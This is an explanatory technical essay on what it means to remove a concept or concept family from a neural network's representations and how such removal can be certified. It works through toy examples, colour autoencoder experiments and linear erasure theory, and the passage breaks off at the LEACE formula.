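# Certifying the removal of a family of concepts from a neural network's representations

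## What it means to remove a concept and to certify the removal

Concept removal means editing a trained neural network so that it no longer represents, or no longer uses, something it has learned. The edit can be as small as setting one neuron to zero. It can also remove a large group of internal dimensions that together are thought to encode a family of related concepts, such as every hue or everything the network has learned about biology.

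Suppose an engineer finds forty dimensions in an image model that respond to colour, deletes them, and reports that the model no longer has any concept of hue. Her report is harder to check than the deletion itself, because it could mean that nothing passes through the deleted dimensions any more, or that the rest of the model carries no trace of hue. A reader would probably also take it to mean that the model still recognises shapes, and that nobody can restore the hues with brief retraining. One of these claims can be false even when the evidence for another is excellent.

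At each layer, a network computes a vector of activations for its input, called the *representation* of the input at that layer. A *direction* is a unit vector in the space of representations along which researchers take a concept to vary. A single neuron is a special case, where the direction is a coordinate axis. A *block* is a set of latent (internal) dimensions, or the subspace they span, that an editor removes together. Researchers assume as a working hypothesis that concepts line up with directions. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) worry that this hypothesis is too restrictive, citing a long record of neurons that each help represent several concepts.

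A *concept family* is a set of related concepts that someone wants to remove together. The motive is often to reduce danger or liability. Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026), in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, work on image generators that can produce sexual and violent pictures, imitate protected artistic styles and reproduce the faces of real people. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) treats the removal of knowledge from language models as a security measure and grades it by the attacker it can withstand. A lender may want a representation of loan applicants that contains no information about their sex or ethnicity. Researchers may also remove a family to see what the model can no longer do and infer what it was relying on.

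### A network with three dimensions

A toy network represents grey, blue or red objects, each small or large, in three dimensions. The first coordinate is 1 for red objects and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 for blue objects and 0 otherwise. The third is 1 for large objects and 0 for small ones, plus 0.5 if the object is red, because training happened to encode some redness there too. The hue family consists of red and blue, and the obvious block to delete is the first two coordinates.

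| Object | Representation | After deleting the block |
|---|---|---|
| small grey | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| small blue | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| small red | (1, 0, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) |
| large grey | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| large blue | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| large red | (1, 0, 1.5) | (0, 0, 1.5) |

*Projection* makes this deletion while the network runs, by subtracting the block's component from each representation. For a single direction v, this means multiplying by I − vvᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Turning the subtraction off restores the original network exactly. *Weight ablation* changes the network itself, by zeroing the weights that write to the first two coordinates and the weights that later layers use to read them. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, zero a neuron's bias along with its incoming weights, since a neuron with a leftover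 bias can keep sending a constant signal. Geiger and colleagues list ablations that, instead of zeroing, substitute an average activation, add random noise, or copy in the activation from a different input.

### Four claims about one deletion

*Disconnection* is the claim that no signal passes through the removed part. It holds in the toy network after weight ablation because later layers multiply the first two coordinates by zero, so no value placed there can change any output.

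*Absence*, the claim that what remains does not reveal the family, fails here. Blue is gone, since small blue and small grey objects now have the same representation, and so do the large ones. But every red object has a third coordinate of 0.5 or 1.5 and no other object does, so a *probe* (a separate predictor trained to read a concept from a representation) can identify the red objects without error. Calling an object red when the third coordinate exceeds 1.25 is right for five of the six objects, while always answering "not red" is right for four. The deletion therefore lacks even *linear guardedness*, the property that no linear predictor does better than a constant guess.

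The engineer can repair this by deleting the direction along which redness actually varies, (1, 0, 0.5), together with the blue axis, which removes both hues from the table. But that projection sends the size direction (0, 0, 1) to (−0.4, 0, 0.8), so a later layer that reads size from the third coordinate receives 0.8 instead of 1. *Selectivity* is the claim that the retained concepts are unharmed, and harm to them is *collateral damage*. Some collateral damage is generally to be expected because, as *MANCE* (Avitan, 2026) explains, representations encode many concepts correlated with the one an editor wants to erase.

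Such overlap is common because networks can store more concepts than they have dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles. This is called *superposition*. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) examines the extreme case, in which two features point in opposite directions along one axis, so deleting the axis to remove one feature also removes the other.

*Permanence*, finally, is the claim that nobody can easily regain the concept by changing or retraining the network. Projection provides no permanence against someone who controls the code. Weight ablation does better, but in the toy network a retrained output layer can still use the 0.5 in the third coordinate. Samanta and colleagues show how easy recovery can be when an edit only silences an output. They trained 100 small autoencoders (networks that compress an input and reconstruct it) to stop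 reporting one feature, while holding the compressing half fixed. Restoring one number per model, the bias of the silenced output, raised the probability that an input with the feature scored above an input without it from 0.505, which is chance, to 0.815. Restoring the bias no longer worked in models where the suppression training could also change the compressing half, so how long a removal lasts depends on which parameters the edit changed.

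Real methods, like toy examples, can satisfy one of these claims without satisfying another. *BARRIER* (2026) offers guarantees of selectivity, which limit how much a protected layer can change while a target concept is removed, but its ethics statement disclaims any guarantee of absence, that is, that the target has gone. Uddin and colleagues report a small, deliberately entangled network in which ablation provably pushed a skill's output below its threshold everywhere in the region they examined. Varying the forbidden input could still move that output by as much as 10, down from 63 before ablation, so information about the skill's trigger was still getting through.

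### What an ablation can reveal

Geiger and colleagues define concept erasure formally, which clarifies what an ablation experiment establishes. For each concept, they specify the degraded behaviour that erasing it should produce. For example, a captioning model without the concept "dog" should caption pictures of dogs inaccurately. They then describe the whole network with three variables: the input, the output, and a switch set to 1 if the concept has been erased and 0 if it has not. The output is the same as the original network's unless the switch is 1 and the input involves the concept, in which case it is the degraded behaviour. The erasure succeeds exactly when the ablated network matches this description.

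The description has no variable for the concept or its possible values, so an ablation can show whether a network uses a concept, but not how. The definition also concerns only outputs, so it covers the selectivity of behaviour but not the absence of the concept. A network can caption dogs badly even though a probe can still detect them in its activations.

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, test representations and behaviour separately. They built synthetic images of 18 classes, each a combination of a layout, a shape and a stroke style, and removed one of these concepts at a time from the representations of five vision models. One test requires that a probe can no longer detect the removed concept but can still detect the others. Another requires that accuracy falls to chance on classifications that depend on the removed concept and stays the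 same on those that don't. The models did well on the first test but failed the second. The removal method collapses only directions that separate a concept linearly, and Lovering and Pavlick used linear probes and classifiers to match, so the good result on the first test applies only to linearly encoded information.

### Tests, bounds and proofs

Evidence for any of the four claims comes in three grades. A *passed test* covers the inputs or attacks that someone tried. A *quantitative bound* gives a numerical limit on what may remain, under stated assumptions. A *proof* establishes the property for every case within its assumptions. Only bounds and proofs count as *certificates* here.

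A practical weakness of tests is that a model can pass because the auditor tried too few attacks. Mansi and colleagues attacked three image generators from which other researchers' methods had supposedly removed sexual content. With 100 attack queries, the success rate was 0 per cent for all three, so an auditor who stopped there would have passed them all. With 10,000 queries, the rates were 8, 60 and 65 per cent and still rising.

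Uddin and colleagues prove a theoretical weakness of testing on a finite set of inputs. For any such set, there is an edited network that appears to have lost a skill at every test input but still has it somewhere between them. The construction uses three ReLU neurons, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Weighted 1, −2 and 1, their outputs add up to a narrow tent that rises from zero to a peak and falls back to zero. If the tent lies between two neighbouring test points, no test detects it. In their example, the skill appears to be removed at all 40,401 points of a grid, but a solver then finds it in a band 0.0006 wide.

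Of 160 trained models with four or five inputs, three developed pockets of this kind without anyone planting them. The pockets occupied less than about 1.5 millionths of the input space. Whether pockets this small matter depends on whether an adversary samples inputs at random or searches for one that works. The theorem covers only deterministic tests that use inputs and outputs alone, so it does not apply to random sampling or inspection of the weights.

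Mansi and colleagues reach the middle grade by random sampling. They vary the text embedding of a concept (the vector that the generator receives in place of the prompt) within a bounded neighbourhood, generate images, and use classifiers to detect whether the concept appears. They then add margins for sampling error and classifier error. For violent content in an unedited SDXL-Turbo generator, the observed rates sum to 0.426 and the margins to 0.311, so they certify with 99 per cent confidence that the probability of producing the concept is at most 0.737.

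This is a real bound, but it applies to the average over a chosen distribution of variations, not to the worst prompt. In 4 of 36 comparisons, at least one attack succeeded more often than the certified figure. Mansi and colleagues attribute this to barely coherent prompts that their search direction missed. The inequality behind the 99 per cent confidence level also assumes independent samples, but the roughly 138,000 text samples in this example come from 714 prompts, so that level is probably somewhat too high.

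To prove removal, Uddin and colleagues use a solver to search a region of inputs for any on which the edited network still has the skill. If the solver shows that none exists, removal holds throughout the region. Running the same query on a second skill certifies that it is preserved. Exact proofs worked only up to a transformer eight units wide. A looser method, which computes guaranteed limits on the output, reached a two-layer transformer 64 units wide and certified removal for embedding noise of up to 0.0091. That proof is sound but covers a very small region, since swapping a single token moves the embedding by 2.94, about 324 times as far.

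### Certified removal of training data

In machine unlearning, the study of how to make a trained model forget, "certified removal" already has a strict meaning, and it is not any of the four claims above. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, start from a person who asks for their data back. Let A be a randomised training algorithm, D the training set, x the example to delete, and M the procedure that edits the trained model. M achieves ε-certified removal if, for every training set D, every x in it and every set T of possible models,

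e^(−ε) ≤ P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) / P(A(D without x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε.

The numerator concerns the edited model, the denominator a model retrained from scratch without x. With ε = 0.1 the two probabilities differ by at most about 10 per cent whichever set T one picks, so nobody who examines the model can tell with any confidence whether it ever saw x. A relaxed version adds a small δ:

P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D without x) ∈ T) + δ,

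and the same with the two models exchanged. Here δ limits the probability that the ε bound fails.

Guo and colleagues show that edited parameters can lie close to the retrained ones and still reveal the removed example. In a linear model where each training example has its own weight, that weight is exactly zero if the example was never present, so any nonzero value reveals that it was. Their method therefore corrects the parameters with one optimisation step and relies on random noise, added during training, to mask any remaining trace of the example. The guarantee holds for linear models with a convex loss. It extends to a linear layer on top of a deep network if that network learned from public data or under differential privacy (training that hides the influence of any single example). Guo and colleagues list models with non-convex losses, which include ordinary deep networks, as unsupported.

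The main obstacle to using this definition for concepts is that no list exists of the examples that teach a concept family. With such a list, one could try to apply the definition directly, since *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) already gives it for a whole set of deleted examples. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) notes that earlier work on removing a "domain" or "concept" did not define the scope precisely. It argues that the ideal list would include paraphrases and logical consequences that may appear nowhere in the training data. In practice researchers use a stand-in, which *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) describes as a dataset that approximates the domain. *Confess What You Know* (2026) traces failures of unlearning to mismatches between the chosen examples and what the model has memorized. The retrained model needed for the comparison is usually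 unavailable too, because few people have access to the full training corpus of a large language model.

Even a perfect list would not be enough. An image model retrained without any photograph whose caption names a colour would still be trained on coloured photographs, and would very likely learn colours from them. An edited model could be statistically indistinguishable from that retrained model, with ε close to zero, and still represent red. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) extends the definition from whole examples to individual features and labels, but it also compares the edited model with one retrained on corrected data, so someone must be able to correct the data.

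A certificate for a concept family therefore needs another definition of the family, either a label on each input or a rule that decides when a behaviour counts as an instance. The skills that Uddin and colleagues certify all have such a rule, for example whether the input contains more opening than closing quotation marks, but they concede that real harmful capabilities have no such rule. Hues are easy to define because a short program can compute them from pixel values. For biology, a person has to decide what belongs to the family before its removal can be certified.

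## One direction and a whole block, removed from the same small network

Colour is a convenient test case for removing a concept family because hues are easy to define. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, trained small networks to reproduce colours. They removed red from some of the networks, where they had placed it along a single direction. They removed every hue from another, where they had gathered the hues into a two-dimensional block. How well removing all the hues worked depends on what one can reasonably expect from removing red alone.

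### Disconnection for one direction and for many

For a single neuron, disconnection by weight ablation is a fact of algebra, as it was in the toy network, and needs no experiment. The same holds for a direction v. Projection replaces the representation z with z′ = z − (v·z)v. The component of z′ along v is v·z − (v·z)(v·v), which is zero because v has length one. For a block of k dimensions, the editor takes k perpendicular unit vectors that span it, makes them the columns of a matrix V, and computes z′ = z − VVᵀz. Then

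Vᵀz′ = Vᵀz − (VᵀV)Vᵀz = Vᵀz − Vᵀz = 0,

because VᵀV is the identity matrix. Nothing in the argument depends on k, so an editor can certify disconnection as rigorously for a thousand dimensions as for one.

The vectors have to be perpendicular if they are deleted one at a time. Suppose an editor deletes the direction (1, 0) and then (0.6, 0.8) from the representation (0, 1). The first deletion changes nothing, since the first coordinate is already zero. The second subtracts 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (−0.48, 0.36), so the first coordinate is no longer zero. The two directions together span the whole plane, so correctly deleting the block would have left (0, 0).

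Normalisation, which rescales every representation to a fixed length, can also let a disconnected neuron affect the output. Suppose an editor zeroes only the outgoing weights of the first of two neurons, so that later layers use only the second coordinate. Normalisation rescales (3, 4) to (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 4) to (0, 1), so the second coordinate still depends on the first neuron. Zeroing the first neuron's incoming weights and bias as well prevents this.

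Fraser and Wielopolski normalise their representations and zero the bias and both sets of weights. They also tried removing the dimension from the architecture. In *Experiment 2.9.1*, one of the notebooks that accompany the paper, the two kinds of edited network have the same errors to nine decimal places, as expected if nothing was passing through the zeroed dimension.

### What deleting one direction can show

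A neuron can respond strongly to a concept without being much use to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, measured this in image classifiers by holding one unit at zero and recording the rise in the network's error. A unit here is a neuron or, in a convolutional network, a whole feature map (the grid of activations that one filter produces). They scored each unit's selectivity as

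(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its average activation for the class that excites it most and μ_rest its average for all other classes. A score of 1 means that the unit responds to one class only.

In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so deleting the more selective units tended to do less damage. Morcos and colleagues measured error over all classes together, so harm confined to one class would show only faintly. Still, an engineer can't assume that deleting a neuron that responds to a concept will remove that concept. They also point out that a network can store the same information along several directions, in which case deleting one copy changes little.

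Some of their experiments came close to deleting blocks. They zeroed more and more units in random order, which they compare to removing larger and larger subspaces. Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true ones. To test random directions as well as individual units, they added random noise to all units at once. The networks that had memorised shuffled labels were again more fragile.

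Random directions have since become the usual control for a deletion, because removing anything might do some harm. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) applies this control to sentiment in three language models. Deleting the axis that runs from negative to positive feeling lowered the accuracy of sentiment classification by 5 to 37 percentage points, while deleting random directions of equal norm lowered it by at most 0.88. That difference is persuasive on its own. The paper also reports the gap as 12 to 196 standard deviations, but these figures deserve little weight because each standard deviation comes from only three random draws.

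However, this control is lenient. A random direction in a space of d dimensions carries on average 1/d of a representation's squared length, or about 0.02 per cent when d is 4,096. An axis that encodes a prominent concept may carry much more, so some of the extra damage could come from removing more of the activation. A stricter control would delete directions that carry as much of the squared length as the concept's axis.

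A concept can remain in a network even when deleting a direction has a large effect. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), deleting one sentiment direction removed 76 per cent of a model's above-chance accuracy on a standard sentiment test. After such a loss, a classifier that had been right 90 per cent of the time on a two-way choice would still be right about 60 per cent of the time. Nearly half of the effect came from commas, where the model had stored a summary of the sentiment in the preceding words, so deleting the direction only at emotional words would have missed that part.

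### The value that replaces the activation

To delete a neuron while the network runs, an editor has to put some constant in place of its activation. Any constant disconnects the neuron, since a constant carries no information about the input, but the choice affects how much harm the deletion does. If a later layer multiplies the activation a by a weight w, then substituting c changes the result by w(c − a). The average squared change is

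w² × [variance of a + (mean of a − c)²],

which is smallest when c is the mean.

Morcos and colleagues found the opposite when they deleted feature maps from networks trained on CIFAR-10. Substituting zero did significantly less damage than substituting the mean. A likely reason is that many of these units output zero for most inputs. A unit that outputs 10 for one input in ten and 0 for the rest has a mean of 1. Substituting zero changes its output on only a tenth of the inputs, by 10 each. Substituting the mean changes its output on every input, by 9 on a tenth of them and by 1 on the rest. The average squared change is slightly lower with the mean (9 against 10), but across many deleted units, the small shifts can add up on inputs that zeroing would have left unchanged.

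The editor could also search for the constant that keeps the edited network's error lowest. Fraser and Wielopolski suggest this refinement for their own networks and credit it to Li and Janson, who call it optimal ablation. On the data used for the search, the best constant can't give a higher error than zero or the mean, because both are among the candidates. How important a neuron looks can therefore depend on the replacement, so a measurement of collateral damage means little unless the editor states which one was used.

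### A colour network designed for deletion

Fraser and Wielopolski trained autoencoders. An encoder turns a colour's red, green and blue channels, each between 0 and 1, into four or five latent numbers, and a decoder turns these back into a colour. Between the two, the network divides the latent vector z by its length to give ẑ, so every colour becomes a point on a unit sphere. Everything the decoder receives passes through this layer, so it is a good place for a deletion. Large language models have residual connections that carry information past individual layers, and Fraser and Wielopolski leave open whether their method would work there.

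Most editors look for a concept's direction after training. Fraser and Wielopolski choose the direction beforehand and add penalties to the training loss that draw the concept towards it. (Gradient routing, which pursues a similar aim, restricts which parameters each training example can change.) Besides the reconstruction error, the loss can include these terms:

| Term | Penalty | Samples it applies to | Effect |
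|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | average of (ẑᵢ·ẑⱼ)¹⁰⁰ over pairs | all | spreads colours over the sphere |
| Anchor | 1 − ẑ·v | those with the label "red" | draws red towards direction v |
| Subspace | sum of squared coordinates outside the block | those with the label "vibrant" | draws strong colours into the block |
| Anti-anchor | ẑ·(−v) when positive, otherwise 0 | all | keeps colours away from the direction opposite red |
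| Anti-subspace | sum of squared coordinates inside the reserved dimensions | all | clears those dimensions |

The exponent of 100 makes the separation term very local. Two representations with a cosine similarity of 0.99 contribute 0.37, while two with a similarity of 0.9 contribute 0.00003.

The labels are sparse and deliberately noisy. A sample receives the label "red" with probability 0.08 × [r(1 − g/2 − b/2)]⁸, so pure red gets it 8 per cent of the time, and an orange halfway between red and yellow gets it 0.8 per cent of the time. In an average run, about 83 of the 96,064 training samples had the label, or 0.09 per cent. The samples were drawn repeatedly from a grid of only 512 colours, so the network saw each colour about 188 times, and pure red had its label about 15 of those times. The percentage is small because training repeated a tiny set of inputs many times, so it does not indicate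 how many labels a richer domain would need.

In the main four-dimensional network, about 108 more samples had the label "vibrant", which depends on saturation and brightness. With both labels in use, the strong colours form a colour wheel in the plane of the first two dimensions. Red lies at (1, 0, 0, 0), cyan lies opposite, near (−1, 0, 0, 0), and lime and purple lie at right angles to both.

### Removing red

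Fraser and Wielopolski predicted the error that each kind of deletion should cause for pure red, (1, 0, 0). Projection takes place after normalisation and removes nearly the whole of red's representation, leaving the decoder with almost no input. They assume that it then falls back on its biases and produces middle grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The mean squared error over the three channels would be

[(1 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)²] / 3 = 1/4.

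Weight ablation takes effect before normalisation, so normalisation rescales whatever remains. Suppose the encoder represents red as (1, 0.03, 0.04, 0). Zeroing the first dimension leaves (0, 0.03, 0.04, 0), a vector of length 0.05, which normalisation stretches twentyfold to (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0). Small components that hardly mattered before the deletion now determine the whole output. Fraser and Wielopolski treat that output as a random colour (r, g, b) with each channel uniform between 0 and 1. The averages of (1 − r)², g² and b² are then 1/3 each, so the expected error is also 1/3.

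They report errors of 0.284 for projection in a four-dimensional network and 0.343 for weight ablation in a five-dimensional one. The values they describe as theoretical bounds, 1/4 and 1/3, are expected values under assumptions about the decoder, so the error can be higher or lower. For example, projecting red out of the five-dimensional network gave 0.213, and a decoder that turned red into cyan would have an error of 1.

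An error that matches the predicted 1/3 is also weak evidence that the output is random, since a decoder that always output black would have an error of exactly 1/3 for red. As with the choice of replacement value, the size of the error depends on which colour the network outputs in place of red, and it doesn't measure how much information about red remains.

The notebooks *Experiment 2.4.1* and *Experiment 2.9.1* give the rise in error for twelve fully saturated hues:

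| Hue | Projection, 4 dimensions | Weight ablation, 4 dimensions | Weight ablation, 5 dimensions with one reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.284 | 0.333 | 0.343 |
| Orange | 0.154 | 0.137 | 0.143 |
| Yellow | 0.046 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Lime | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Green | 0.000 | 0.035 | 0.001 |
| Teal | 0.000 | 0.140 | 0.000 |
| Cyan | 0.000 | 0.341 | 0.000 |
| Azure | 0.000 | 0.153 | 0.000 |
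| Blue | 0.000 | 0.034 | 0.000 |
| Purple | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Magenta | 0.048 | 0.034 | 0.009 |
| Pink | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.124 |

In the four-dimensional network, weight ablation damaged cyan and its neighbouring colours as badly as red and its neighbours. The network represented both red and cyan along the first dimension, with red at the positive end and cyan at the negative end. Zeroing that dimension removed almost all of each colour's representation, and normalisation then stretched what was left. Lime and purple had no component along the dimension, so they were undamaged.

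Projection spared cyan because the code in *Experiment 2.4.1* subtracts the red component only when a colour's representation lies within 90 degrees of red, and cyan's does not. The ordinary projection z − (v·z)v would have reduced cyan to almost nothing as well. The two columns for this network therefore differ partly because the projection used here is one-sided and the other edit is not.

To make weight ablation selective, Fraser and Wielopolski reserved the first dimension for red. Early in training, the anti-subspace penalty pushed every colour, including red, off that dimension, while the anti-anchor penalty kept colours away from its negative end. The anchor became dominant at around step 200 of 1,500 and drew red into the cleared space. By step 750, the anti-subspace penalty had dropped almost to zero. After ablation, the error for cyan did not rise, and the error for light grey rose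 slightly, by 0.0025, equivalent to a shift of about 5 per cent of the range in each channel.

The reserved network also had a fifth latent dimension and an extra hidden layer in both encoder and decoder, which *Experiment 2.9.1* justifies as allowing the latent space to warp more. The extra dimension also matters for a reason the paper doesn't give. A colour has three independent channels, and a sphere in four dimensions has three degrees of freedom, just enough to represent them. Deleting one dimension and renormalising leaves a sphere with two degrees of freedom, from which a smooth decoder can produce a sheet of colours but can't fill the colour cube. Some damage to colours other than red was therefore unavoidable in the four-dimensional network, whatever penalties were used. In five dimensions, three degrees of freedom remain after the deletion, so comparing the two networks doesn't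 show how much the penalties achieved by themselves.

Orange and pink lost a good deal of accuracy in every version. Fraser and Wielopolski count this as correct because they want the error to rise with a colour's similarity to red, but it would be collateral damage to someone who wanted to remove red and keep orange. For projection, they expect the error to rise with the square of that similarity, because the edit moves a representation by |ẑ·v|, the decoder is roughly linear over short distances, and the error is the square of the resulting change in output. For weight ablation, they observed a cubic relationship and offer a tentative explanation.

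Their selectivity score is R², the squared correlation between the error and the appropriate power of similarity to red. They trained 60 networks from different random starts for each design. For projection, the score averaged 0.95 and ranged from 0.88 to 0.99. For weight ablation with a reserved dimension, it averaged 0.86 and ranged from 0.06 to 0.98, so at least one training run failed almost completely.

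Each network in the table is the most selective of 60 runs, so it is not typical. Fraser and Wielopolski first kept the networks that no other network beat on every criterion, and then chose the most selective of those, which is always the most selective of the 60. They are open about this, and it is reasonable for a demonstration, but an engineer who trained one network would have to measure its selectivity rather than rely on the table.

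A high R² would not show that the network had lost red entirely, either. R² stays the same if every error shrinks tenfold, so a network that had barely lost red could score just as well.

### Removing every hue

For the block, Fraser and Wielopolski went back to four dimensions and a single hidden layer. They used the "vibrant" label to draw strong colours into the first two dimensions, with no anchor for red and no penalty to keep other colours out. They then deleted both dimensions, once by projection (this time two-sided) and once by weight ablation. *Experiment 2.7.1*, the notebook for this deletion, predicts a high error for vibrant colours and a low one for unsaturated colours, and the results bear this out:

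| Colour | Channels | Projection | Weight ablation | Lowest error possible with a grey output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0, 0) | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Lime | (0.5, 1, 0) | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Cyan | (0, 1, 1) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Purple | (0.5, 0, 1) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Black, grey, white | equal | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |

Here weight ablation was selective without a reserved dimension. The colour opposite red on the wheel now also belongs to the family being removed, so its loss is intended. Ablation and normalisation leave a circle, whose one degree of freedom is enough to represent shades of grey.

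This is an easy test of selectivity because the network represents only colours, and the greys are the only ones left to preserve. In a network that also encoded shape or texture, the deletion could damage those representations too.

Fraser and Wielopolski derive no expected error for the block. They report a selectivity score and the spread over training runs for red, but neither for the block. They infer from the rise in error and from pictures of the output that the hue information is gone. *Experiment 2.7*, an earlier notebook based on a single training run, describes the output as "now entirely grayscale", a judgment again based on pictures and made without a probe.

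A short calculation that the paper omits supplies a yardstick. If a network has lost all hue, the most natural output is a grey (t, t, t). For a colour whose channels have mean m, the error of that grey is the variance of the three channels plus (m − t)². The best possible grey is therefore t = m, and its error equals the variance. For pure red the mean is 1/3, and the variance is

[(2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)²] / 3 = 2/9, or about 0.22.

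The colour list in *Experiment 2.4.1* defines lime as a yellowish green with channels (0.5, 1, 0), so its variance is 1/6, the same as purple's. Web standards use the name for pure green, which would have a variance of 2/9.

Most of the unevenness after weight ablation comes from how the error is measured. Lime and purple are closer to grey, so losing their colour produces a smaller error. In *Experiment 2.7*, the primary hues (red, green and blue) came out nearly black, the secondary hues (yellow, cyan and magenta) nearly white, and the hues in between middle grey. Turning red into black or cyan into white gives an error of exactly 1/3, and turning lime or purple into middle grey gives 1/6. The measured values of 0.33, 0.31, 0.16 and 0.19 are close to these, so the errors after weight ablation are consistent with wholly grey output.

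After projection, the decoder must still be producing some colour for red and lime. Their errors are 0.18 and 0.14, both below 2/9, the lowest error a grey output could achieve, and the gaps are too large for rounding to explain. In the red-only experiment, the error for red after projection in the five-dimensional network is 0.213, which is also below 2/9.

The output can be coloured even if the network no longer has any information about the input's hue. Training never included such short vectors, so the decoder might give all of them the same slight tint. Red and cyan are complementary colours, as are lime and purple, so a tint that moves the output closer to one member of a pair moves it away from the other by almost the same amount. The measured errors fit this pattern. The error for red is 0.04 below the limit for grey and the error for cyan is 0.04 above it, while lime is 0.03 below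 and purple 0.03 above.

A single tint can reproduce all four measured errors to within about 0.005 each. If the decoder gives each colour its best grey and then adds a faint orange, (+0.06, +0.01, −0.07), the errors for red, lime, cyan and purple would be 0.185, 0.143, 0.265 and 0.196. A constant tint carries no information about the input, so in that case the low error for red would be harmless.

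Surviving hue can also explain the numbers. If every output kept a tenth of its original colouring, the errors for red and lime would be 0.18 and 0.135. Cyan and purple would match the table if their outputs were also too light or too dark by a little over a quarter of the brightness range. The tint is more likely because it needs fewer coincidences, but four rounded errors aren't enough to rule out surviving hue.

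A probe could show whether hue information survived the deletion or only a constant tint remains. Red, green and blue all have a channel mean of 1/3, so their brightness doesn't distinguish them. One would train the probe on the two coordinates that remain after projection, using shades of these three hues matched for brightness, and test it on held-out shades. If it predicted the hue correctly much more than a third of the time, hue information would have survived, whereas a constant tint would leave its accuracy at chance. A failure would be less conclusive, since a different kind of probe might still succeed.

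Some information about the family necessarily survives projection, because every representation has length one before the edit. By Pythagoras, the squared length of what remains is one minus the squared length of the part removed. Greys lie almost wholly outside the block, so their representations keep a length close to one, while those of strongly coloured inputs become much shorter. A predictor can therefore use length to estimate how strongly coloured an input was, but not its hue.

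Weight ablation hides this clue from the decoder, because normalisation restores every vector to length one. The clue is still present just before normalisation, and Fraser and Wielopolski warn that unusually small values there could reveal a removed capability to someone who inspects the encoder.

The two remaining coordinates do not treat all hues alike either, because the output still depends on the input colour. If red, lime, cyan and purple all produced the same output, the combined error for red and cyan would exceed that for lime and purple by exactly 1/6, or about 0.17, whatever that output was. The actual difference is 0.10 after projection and 0.29 after weight ablation.

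Brightness explains at least part of this. Fraser and Wielopolski report that after the deletion, red, green and blue become darker while yellow, cyan and magenta become lighter. They attribute the pattern to the geometry of the colour cube, where primary hues are closer to black and secondary hues are closer to white. The remaining brightness therefore separates primary hues from secondary ones.

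If the outputs for the twelve saturated hues fall cleanly into the three shades seen in *Experiment 2.7*, three hues come out dark, three light and six in between. An observer who sees only the shade and guesses a hue from the matching group would be right a quarter of the time on average, compared with one time in twelve for a blind guess. So by a strict standard of absence, the family has not been removed, even if every output is perfectly grey.

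Choosing a better block would not fix this, because lightness, the retained concept, is a clue to hue. At full saturation yellow is lighter than blue, and a network that preserves lightness must preserve that difference. The clue would disappear only if the inputs included every hue equally often at every level of brightness, which depends on the data, not the edit.

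## What can be proved about linear erasure, for one concept and for many

Pictures of grey output cannot prove that a network has lost every hue, because a proof must show that no predictor trained on what remains could recover one. This is easier to prove for linear predictors alone. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly when a representation is linearly guarded and derived the smallest edit that makes it so. Their proof extends from one concept to a list, although guarding a list leaves more information behind than one might expect.

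### When a representation is linearly guarded

Let x be the representation of an input, and let the label c be 1 if the input contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't. If a fraction p of inputs contain the concept, the covariance between x and c is the vector

C = p(1 − p) × (mean of x with the concept − mean of x without it),

which is zero exactly when the two means are equal. Belrose and colleagues prove that this condition is both necessary and sufficient for linear guardedness. With more than two classes, all of them must have the same mean.

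If every class has the same mean, no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess, provided the loss is a convex function of the output, as squared error and cross-entropy are. A linear predictor's average output over a class is its output at the class mean, so equal means give equal average outputs. By Jensen's inequality, replacing every output in a class by the class average cannot raise the expected loss. Since the averages are equal, this replacement turns the predictor into a constant guess.

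For the converse, suppose the means differ. Consider a logistic regression with all weights zero that always predicts the probability p. The gradient of its expected cross-entropy with respect to the weights is −C, which is nonzero because the means differ. A small step of the weights along C therefore gives a predictor with lower loss than the constant one.

The theorem concerns convex losses, and accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose the representation is a single number, equal to −1, −1, −1 and 3 for four inputs with the concept and to 1, 1, 1 and −3 for four inputs without it. Both means are zero, so the concept is linearly guarded, and a fitted logistic regression would give the number no weight. Yet guessing "present" whenever the number is negative is right for six of the eight inputs, while a constant guess is right for four. An auditor who measures accuracy may therefore find a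 signal that the certificate does not rule out.

### The smallest edit that guards a concept

An affine edit replaces x with Ax + b, where A is a matrix and b a constant vector. The covariance with the label then becomes AC, so the edit guards the concept exactly when AC = 0. Many matrices meet this condition. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the affine edit that meets it with the smallest mean squared change to x:

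r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ).

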